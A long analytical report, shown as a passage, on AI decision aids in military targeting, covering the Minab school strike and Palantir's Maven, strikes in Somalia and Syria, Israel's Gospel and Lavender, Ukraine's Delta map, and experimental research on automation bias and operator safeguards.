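A US official gave Associated Press a similar account, in which one analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the discovery did not spread widely enough. This official may not be one of Bloomberg's sources, though all of them may be relying on the same inquiry. In Bloomberg's version, the note described new walls and a painted yard, which would have left a reader to work out that the building was a school.

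The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, plans to move to a more automated system called the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the move is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Other countries besides Iran have had old entries. Some of the target data that US forces had for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

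Finishing MARS on time would have helped only if the new system had included the tool that held the note. Even then, either the system would have had to show planners that the note and the label conflicted, or someone would have had to decide which was correct.

The planners also used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited by NDTV. This is puzzling because a commercial image from 2018, more than seven years before the strike, already showed the football pitch and play markings. The planners' images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show a playground. Or they may have shown it clearly, and someone who expected a base may have taken it for part of one. In that case, a newer image might not have prevented the mistake.

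### How more than 1,000 targets passed review

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Guard compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. They think it was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. Nobody has said publicly whether they asked for one at Minab. The former leaders were describing normal practice, so their account is weak evidence of what reviewers did there.

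Reviewers also had little time. Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

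The hurry was partly a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation. A unit under fire may have to act on the record it has, but a commander who sets the opening date can leave an unchecked building off the first day's list and strike it later.

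US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Without vetting, a lawyer could find a strike on a naval base lawful and a commander could judge it useful, even though neither had checked that the building was part of the base.

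A specialist in civilian harm might have questioned the label, but none reviewed the site, and the rules did not require such a review. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian harm programme in 2025. The programme, launched in 2022, called for mapping civilians' locations in real time before an attack. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon cut its civilian harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

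The label was already wrong in 2019 and stayed wrong while the programme was running, so these cuts cannot have caused the error, though they may help explain why nobody caught it. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists, which officially record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He also said that staff knew the lists were out of date while he worked there.

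According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military label stayed high as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target. If five reviewers each independently caught half of all wrong labels, only about 3 per cent of wrong labels would get past all five. But if all five relied only on the same database entry, a label that misled the first would probably mislead the others too, and their approvals would add no evidence.

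The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Officials told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike. This seems to contradict the view that reviewers had no reason to question the label. Both could be true if the warnings were about Iranian targets in general, or if they reached the commanders but not the people who examined this site.

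### The strike and the number of dead

US officials say that the strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time. A Minab resident told Amnesty International that at around 10, school staff began calling parents to collect their children (*Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026). The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45. The newspaper Etemad Online (2026) gives 11:20, and the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* gives about 11:15. These times place the strike about 45 to 80 minutes after staff began calling parents.

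The Pentagon's inquiry concluded that US forces hit the school with two Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Common Dreams. That finding is unpublished, but other evidence supports it. The news site Drop Site obtained pictures of fragments from the scene, which an independent weapons inspector identified as Tomahawk remnants. Iran is not known to have such missiles. Airwars (2026) reports that at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. AP could not establish how many weapons struck the school itself.

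Iran's foreign ministry called the attack a "double-tap", meaning a second strike on the same place soon after the first, according to Middle East Eye. Etemad Online also describes a second missile shortly after the first. But a preschool teacher who survived told Drop Site that she heard two sounds at the same time.

Amnesty International (2026) concluded that the attackers hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight impact sites in a satellite image taken on 4 March, and found that the weapons were accurate and guided and had not gone astray. Common Dreams reports that a UN fact-finding mission called the school the "intended point of impact". The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building US forces aimed at, so the mistake was about what the building was.

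If the missiles had separate aim points, somebody also had to select the school from the buildings in the compound. Officials who have spoken to reporters about the inquiry have explained little about that selection.

Estimates of the death toll vary.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Amnesty International | 168 | More than 100 |
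| Iran's foreign ministry, via Middle East Eye | 168 | 168 |
| Etemad Online | 156 | – |
| Bloomberg, via NDTV | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Klare | More than 170 | Most |
| Turse | At least 175 | – |

The Airwars count is the best supported because its researchers spent months establishing names. They identified 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. The foreign ministry was therefore wrong to describe all 168 dead as children.

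The figure of 168 came from Iranian state media, which had reported about 150 the day after the strike. Several organisations that use it may have taken it from there. It also became a political symbol, and Iran's football team wore it on pins at the World Cup. AP noted in its reconstruction that there was still no public list of names against which outsiders could check the official total.

### The dispute over Maven's part

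Accounts differ on AI's role in identifying the target. Klare writes that the school was on "an AI-generated target list", and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti's sources say that people built the list over decades.

Bloomberg's account suggests how both could be true. The site went into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day. By this account, people supplied the false information, and the software may then have raised the site's priority. The resulting list could loosely be called "AI-generated" even though the software only sorted sites that were already known.

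No source establishes that an AI system chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express makes the same point, and Cooper has said that people make the final decisions about what to strike. His statement describes the command's general practice, so it does not show how closely anyone examined this target.

The more serious charge is that staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear how many people expected this, or why. Any who did would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an omission error due to automation bias, like those of the students in the flight simulator who missed events the aid did not announce.

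Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. NDTV reports that since the strike, the company has changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. The change suggests that the earlier version could not do this or did it poorly.

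Palantir's defence and the officials' charge can both be true, because the software may have done everything in the contract while some of its users believed it did more. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that such differences are not uncommon. There is still a dispute over who should have made sure users knew what Maven did not check.

Albergotti's claim that humans were to blame is also compatible with this account, because relying too much on software is a human mistake. The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime", which fits an outdated label. But Albergotti also concludes that the early suspicion of AI was wrong. He wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg reported over-reliance.

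He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software could have compared images or searched the internet for the school. That may be true of software set up to run those checks. But US forces were already using Maven, and the school stayed on the list.

Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, does not fully take either side. He told Albergotti that people risk "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs", and he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting skills had declined as the military neglected the profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting posts.

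It is not known whether Maven could read the tool that held the 2019 note, and knowing this would do much to clarify Maven's role. Maven drew on many data sources, but this tool may not have been among them. If it was, Maven had evidence against the label and did not flag it to the reviewers. Otherwise, Maven could not have found the note, although images or public listings might still have exposed the error.

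It would also help to know how staff would have checked the same target without Maven. The state of the Syrian data suggests that an old label could have misled them even without AI. But Maven reduced hours of work to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources, and staff might not have been able to prepare more than 1,000 targets for one day without it. The software could have made the error less likely if staff had used the time saved to examine each target more closely, but they seem to have used at least some of it to approve more targets.

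### The inquiry and its unpublished report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces were responsible, officials told Bloomberg. The military carried out the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, and the results supported reports of a US strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of CNN's reporting. President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran, and about four months later he said, "I don't think it was us."

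In March the military gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings to the command in April. An official told CNN that the case then needed more work because the mistakes went back years. As of early July, no one had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, a wider review usually done by DIA analysts. One of CNN's sources said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

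Central Command also gave only a few officers access to the interviews with those involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran may not have learned in detail how the database had failed.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. According to NDTV, the mission said that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The United States denies the mission's claims, according to Outlook India. The accusation does not depend on Maven's role, because the attacker must verify a target whatever software its staff use.

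Cooper has been more specific about other incidents. According to Airwars, after the New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, he said that 38 of the 39 cases, all except Minab, had no connection with US munitions.

After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. For Minab, advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon called it ongoing. A House of Representatives bill would, if passed into law, require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30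 days of completion, but that period would not begin while the inquiry remained officially open. In November, Mehr News Agency reported that the Pentagon still said it was investigating.

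## Other records of AI-assisted strikes

For most strikes, outsiders do not know whether the staff used AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews reported uses by the United States, Israel and both sides in Ukraine. It notes that it is difficult to identify a decision aid's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access. Armed forces rarely publish what an aid recommended or how operators responded, so outsiders must rely on counts of strikes and deaths, individual cases, interviews with insiders and officials' figures for output.

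### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Katrina Manson reports that US forces introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007 and records a minimum number of civilian deaths. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows.

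| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but with so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

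The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the new directive had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

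The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the strict rules with strikes under the looser ones. It would be better to compare the strikes of April to November 2017 with those of the next two years, since the same formal rules applied throughout. That comparison would still not account for changes in the ground war or in the number of drones.

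Longer records suggest that the number of strikes depends heavily on who is president. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Strikes fell by more than three-quarters under Biden, which is hard to explain if Maven alone drove the increase after 2017, unless US forces stopped using Maven in Somalia.

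Maven may still have contributed to the increase, because finding more targets is one of its purposes. Comparing only deaths per strike excludes the effect of policy on the number of strikes, but it also excludes any harm Maven caused by making more strikes possible.

People disagree about the death toll as well. US Africa Command said in early 2020 that more than a decade of operations in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal command documents tracking seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The command has since acknowledged harm in cases where it initially denied any, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*.

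The command accepts a claim only if the evidence makes it more likely than not. If ten separate reports each have a 40 per cent chance of being true, the command will reject all ten, although about four are probably true. Airwars, by contrast, may overcount, because some of the strikes it records are only alleged. Officials had confirmed 205 of the 276 US strikes and ground operations that it listed for Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*.

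To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would first need to know which strikes began with one of its detections. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, in the same area and against similar targets. This comparison could still mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest cases. In the cleanest test, researchers would randomly choose which drone crews received the software first, and people who did not know which crews had it would assess the harm to civilians. Researchers would also count the strikes that crews called off, because a detection may reveal a bystander in time to stop a strike.

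Comparing strikes made with and without the software becomes harder as it spreads. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, which leaves hardly any made without it.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths, but concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. This is a fair reply to the advocates, though the same data also cannot show that AI increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, and Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures.

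### The strike on a vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, as Shabibi recounts from Manson's book.

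A survivor named Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, told the US broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. Helicopters then hit the vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

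On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the detection did not show who was inside. Someone had to decide whether the occupants were coming to defend the compound or just passing, and an image of a van at night is poor evidence for either. If the van had carried gunmen, the same detection might have saved soldiers' lives. A test of Maven's accuracy would count the detection as a success in both cases.

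The commander may also have given the vehicle more weight because it appeared suddenly, in the middle of a raid and close to the troops. That would be a reason to expect the same decision if a human observer had spotted the vehicle. To show that the software affected the decision, an investigator would need to know what the screen displayed, what the commander asked and how much time there was. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, almost seven years later, when memories had faded and the first official review was long over.

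### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel's military has used at least two decision aids that recommend targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures. The military has publicly described it as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that it had generated 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza previously.

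The fullest account of the Lavender software is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024) in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phones or addresses often. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe similar tools, which infer a person's links to an armed organisation from contacts with others in its network.

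Some of these signs probably became less informative once the war began. Bombing forced most of Gaza's people from their homes, and families shared or replaced phones. If militants were twice as likely as others to move house in peacetime, a move was some evidence that a person was a militant. Software with the old weights would still raise people's scores for moving after nearly everyone had moved, even though moving then hardly distinguished militants from others.

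Abraham's sources said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Before the military adopted the list, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The 90 per cent figure also depends on who the staff counted as a militant. One source said the training examples of militants had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry. If the staff used the same broad definition, they would have counted civilian officials as correctly marked.

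One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a militant's male relative, a man with the same name or a man who had acquired the militant's old phone.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In April 2024, The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture in which a data scientist from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from known ones. The lecturer also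 said that people made the final decisions. The recording conflicts with the military's denial that it uses such tools, but it doesn't show how carefully people checked the output.

The Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (Dwoskin, 2024) describes the checks in more detail. An Israeli intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer had to approve every recommendation. Other people familiar with the system said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

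This kind of rule matters more than the length of the final review. Suppose Lavender's marks are right 90 per cent of the time, and an independent human source is four times as likely to support a correct mark as a wrong one.

| Supporting sources required | Wrong targets per 1,000 that pass |
|---|---|
| Two | 7 |
| One | 27 |
| None | 100 |

A 20-second final review might do little harm if a second source had already confirmed the target, but if it was the only check, almost nothing would have kept the software's errors from leading to strikes. The Washington Post's reporting makes it less likely that such brief reviews were the whole procedure in every case. It does not disprove the claim about 20 seconds, because the two accounts may describe different units or different weeks of the war. The calculation also assumes that the human source is independent. An informant who names a man because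 soldiers have already asked about him adds much less evidence.

Both articles rely heavily on anonymous insiders, some of whom may want to justify or distance themselves from what they did. The military told the Washington Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. It has not published a sample of Lavender's marks with the outcome of each check, which would let outsiders compare these claims.

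### Delta and false reports in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map with a growing set of connected applications. Volunteers began developing it in the mid-2010s. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* describes how Delta collects information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and reconnaissance units. Centres in eight cities near the front combine the reports, and troops can view the map on phones, tablets and computers.

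James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the command that supports Ukraine, describes the process in an article for the Modern War Institute. Avengers, an AI tool, marks a probable vehicle in a drone's video. A person reviews the mark, labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows (such as "car" or "unknown") and adds it to the map. The entry includes the image, coordinates, time, source and name of the reporting user, whom others can contact. The same entry can hold later observations, which helps prevent duplicate records of one vehicle.

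Delta stores much of the information that a symbol alone leaves out, but users have to open the entry to see it. CSIS put the volume at more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. By mid-2026, users and sensors were adding more than 8 million objects of all kinds a month, or about three a second, according to Censor.NET's *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system* (2026). At that rate, nobody could contact the source of more than a tiny share of them.

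TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* reports that weak verification in the platform's early version let inaccurate entries accumulate until commanders struggled to tell whether the equipment on the map was real. The developers later added information from satellites and about 350 surveillance cameras.

More recent evidence concerns Ukrainian units' reports in general, whether or not they went into Delta. *Defence in Donetsk Oblast* (Balachuk and Diakonov, 2025) cites a June 2025 statement by the Ukrainian analysts' group DeepState that units near Vuhledar had repeatedly claimed to hold settlements and positions they did not control. Euromaidan Press writes that an investigation into the loss of the town of Siversk found that commanders of two brigades had systematically falsified such reports. In Ukrinform's *CinC Syrskyi on communication at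 front*, the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, confirmed that he had received false reports and said that his staff compared several sources for this reason, warning that false reports endanger neighbouring units.

This kind of error would be hard to detect with fusion software. A brigade is usually the best source on where its own soldiers are, so a sensible system gives its report a lot of weight. A commander who sends a false report also has a reason to repeat it, and the repetition adds no new evidence. Drone video could expose the error, but only if someone looked for Russian soldiers in an area the map showed as Ukrainian.

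An accurate map entry can also mislead viewers. According to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Delta shows where Russian forces have entered, but not whether they are only a small sabotage or reconnaissance group. Foreign partners who see the map may therefore think that Russia has occupied an area where fighting continues. Zelenskyy's point is plausible because a single symbol for "enemy present" does not show the size of the force, although he had a political interest in making Russian gains look smaller.

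Much less is public about duplicate and late entries. Andreasen says that units should train with stale tracks, duplicate reports and conflicting labels, but he does not say how often these occur in Delta. Stale tracks could occur because Delta never deletes data, so old positions stay available unless the user filters by time. Duplicates could occur because Delta shares data with Kropyva, a second map system popular with artillery units, but the two are not fully integrated. A howitzer entered separately in both could appear twice unless a person or software matched the entries.

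Ukraine also rewards drone units for hits that Delta has verified. Verification makes it harder for units to exaggerate their hits, but it does not cover a commander's claim to hold a village. Recorded hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The increase could reflect more attacks, better aim or more complete reporting, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the map.

### Claims of speed and scale

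The best-known evidence that decision aids help comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. An assessment quoted by CSIS called the older cell the most efficient in US military history. Even a much smaller saving in labour than this hundredfold one would be remarkable. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not measure accuracy or separate Maven's effect from two decades of other improvements in sensors and communications.

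GZERO Media credits language models with raising the number of targets processed a day from 1,000 to 5,000, a measure of volume. An unnamed official told Manson that these models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. This may be the same claim in different words. To "process" a target could mean detecting an object, proposing it as a target or preparing it for approval, and these steps need very different amounts of checking.

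The figures imply that people could have little time for each target. If 20 people working 12 hours each shared 1,000 targets, they could spend about 14 minutes on each target. With 5,000 targets, they would have less than three minutes.

Speed can also improve accuracy if it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such tools his staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taking his estimate literally, a staff with 1,000 working hours had 30 for analysis, or 18 minutes for each of 100 targets. If software did all the gathering, the staff could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets, but with 5,000 targets they would have only 12 minutes for each, less than before. Commanders decide how many targets to ask for, so the software alone does not determine whether analysis improves.

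Performance against an opponent is more informative than a count of targets. Andreasen describes an exercise in Germany in which a Ukrainian element about the size of a platoon, using Delta, stopped a US armoured brigade, and he uses the result to argue that the US Army should buy Delta. But the Ukrainians also had experienced drone crews, electronic warfare teams and authority to act without asking a distant headquarters, so the exercise cannot show how much the software contributed.

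Manson also described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had chosen them. This is one man's experience, relayed by an author and then a television programme. It fits the experiments in which people checked less as an aid proved reliable, but it does not establish that he made mistakes. Quick acceptance could be reasonable if 999 in 1,000 suggestions were right and a later reviewer examined each one. But if one in ten was wrong and later reviewers assumed he had checked, he would have been passing on errors as approved targets.

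## Safeguards that have been tested and safeguards that are only proposed

Researchers have run controlled experiments with people to test whether displays, explanations and forced pauses stop operators from accepting an aid's suggestions without thinking. They have tested other safeguards, such as letting the software decline to answer, mostly without users. The case for operator exams, compulsory vetting and linked databases rests mainly on argument and past accidents.

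### Showing how reliable an aid is

When a soldier's identification friend or foe (IFF) device gets no reply, it shows "unknown", and the figure ahead could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable such an aid is. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task at different levels of reliability, and the experimenters told half of them the level. Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

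In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested displays that showed the reliability of a target identification aid as either a pie chart or a random mesh. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two were separate. The mesh also helped them distinguish friends from enemies better than the pie chart did, but in a second experiment with still scenes this advantage appeared only at lower reliability levels. These displays take almost no time to read, but somebody has to know how reliable the aid is, which is difficult against a new enemy.

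An average figure also does not show changes from one case to the next. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared two groups of 15 instructor pilots using an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work. An operator can rarely reverse a missile strike, so some of this benefit may not carry over to targeting.

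Later results are mixed. One experiment compared several confidence displays with no display and found no difference in trust or performance. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid in a target detection task. Participants were more willing to follow the aid when it was presented as an expert and stated high confidence, which makes inflated confidence scores more dangerous.

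How uncertainty is shown also matters. According to Gardony and colleagues, people understand frequencies such as "1 out of 10" better than percentages, especially if they are not comfortable with numbers. Animations that flip through possible outcomes also work better than error bars. On a military map, such an animation would make a vehicle's symbol jump between the places where the vehicle might be.

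Telling operators the truth about an aid can also make them ignore it. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that designers of target recognition systems accept many false alarms to avoid missing a target, and that these alarms may reduce operators' trust and reliance. In the earlier example of rare launchers, only 9 per cent of alerts were right, but each alert still made a launcher about 90 times as likely as before. An operator who knows only the 9 per cent figure might stop looking at the alerts.

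### Explanations and forced thinking

Developers often add explanations so that users can spot faulty reasoning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that this rarely works because checking each explanation takes effort. People instead form a general opinion of the software, and some studies suggest that they treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. In those studies, explanations made people rely more on wrong advice.

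Buçinca and colleagues tested an alternative from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. One group had no AI. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups had to do something before they saw the same advice:

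- click a button to request it
- make their own choice, which they could then change
- wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Taken together, the three forced designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with the two designs that showed the AI's advice immediately. Participants still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better without the AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who do not.

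The 30-second wait would add little time in a targeting cell. For 1,000 targets, it would total 8.3 hours, or 25 minutes for each of 20 people. For 5,000 targets, it would be about two hours each. But staff with a long queue might spend the 30 seconds on another target. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes longer because the operator has to study the evidence, which is impossible if the screen shows only a finished label.

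People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be persuaded by it afterwards. In two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified enemies and civilian allies, then received random feedback from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were more inclined to reverse wrong first answers than right ones, but not by enough to prevent the fall. They were also less willing to reverse "civilian ally" than "enemy", which suggests that bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot.

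In *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They considered it more promising to involve users more in the decision, which fits the results with forced designs.

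Much of this research used civilian tasks and participants. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants experienced the same simulated situation differently and made different decisions. An armed force would therefore need to repeat the experiments with its own staff before requiring a forced pause.

### Keeping origins and dates attached

Giving each original observation an identifier lets the software count it only once. The identifier is easy to add when the report first arrives but much harder to add after several systems have copied the report. Where platforms share only processed estimates, covariance intersection limits the effect of double counting but makes the combined estimate somewhat less precise.

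Records of origin and date help only if the software uses them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people value, such as scientific references. A model might also largely ignore a label such as "unconfirmed, from one informant". A safer design would use ordinary code to remove duplicates and expired records before the model reads anything.

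People may also fail to adjust for the date of information even when they know it. Bryant and Smith tested this for the Canadian defence department in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). Participants guarded a simulated checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. They had to shoot only enemies, who differed from friendly soldiers in weapons, uniforms and movement. On a simulated handheld device, they could open a map showing each friendly soldier as a blue dot.

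Twenty-four people did four rounds. The map was up to date in the first and last rounds. In the second and third, it showed positions that were 10 seconds old, but the experimenters told participants about the delay only in the third. Participants shot significantly more friends when the map was delayed, whether or not they knew about the delay. They shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every round.

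A soldier walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 14 metres during the 10-second delay, enough to leave the dot behind. The rounds always came in the same order, so practice should have made the third easier than the second, although habits from earlier rounds may have carried over. The participants were defence staff and students, not infantry. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that printing a date beside a symbol is enough. The software could instead draw a circle around each old position and increase its radius by 1.4 metres every second, so that the user does not have to work out how far the soldier could have walked. Bryant and Smith did not test this.

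### Flagging conflict and declining to answer

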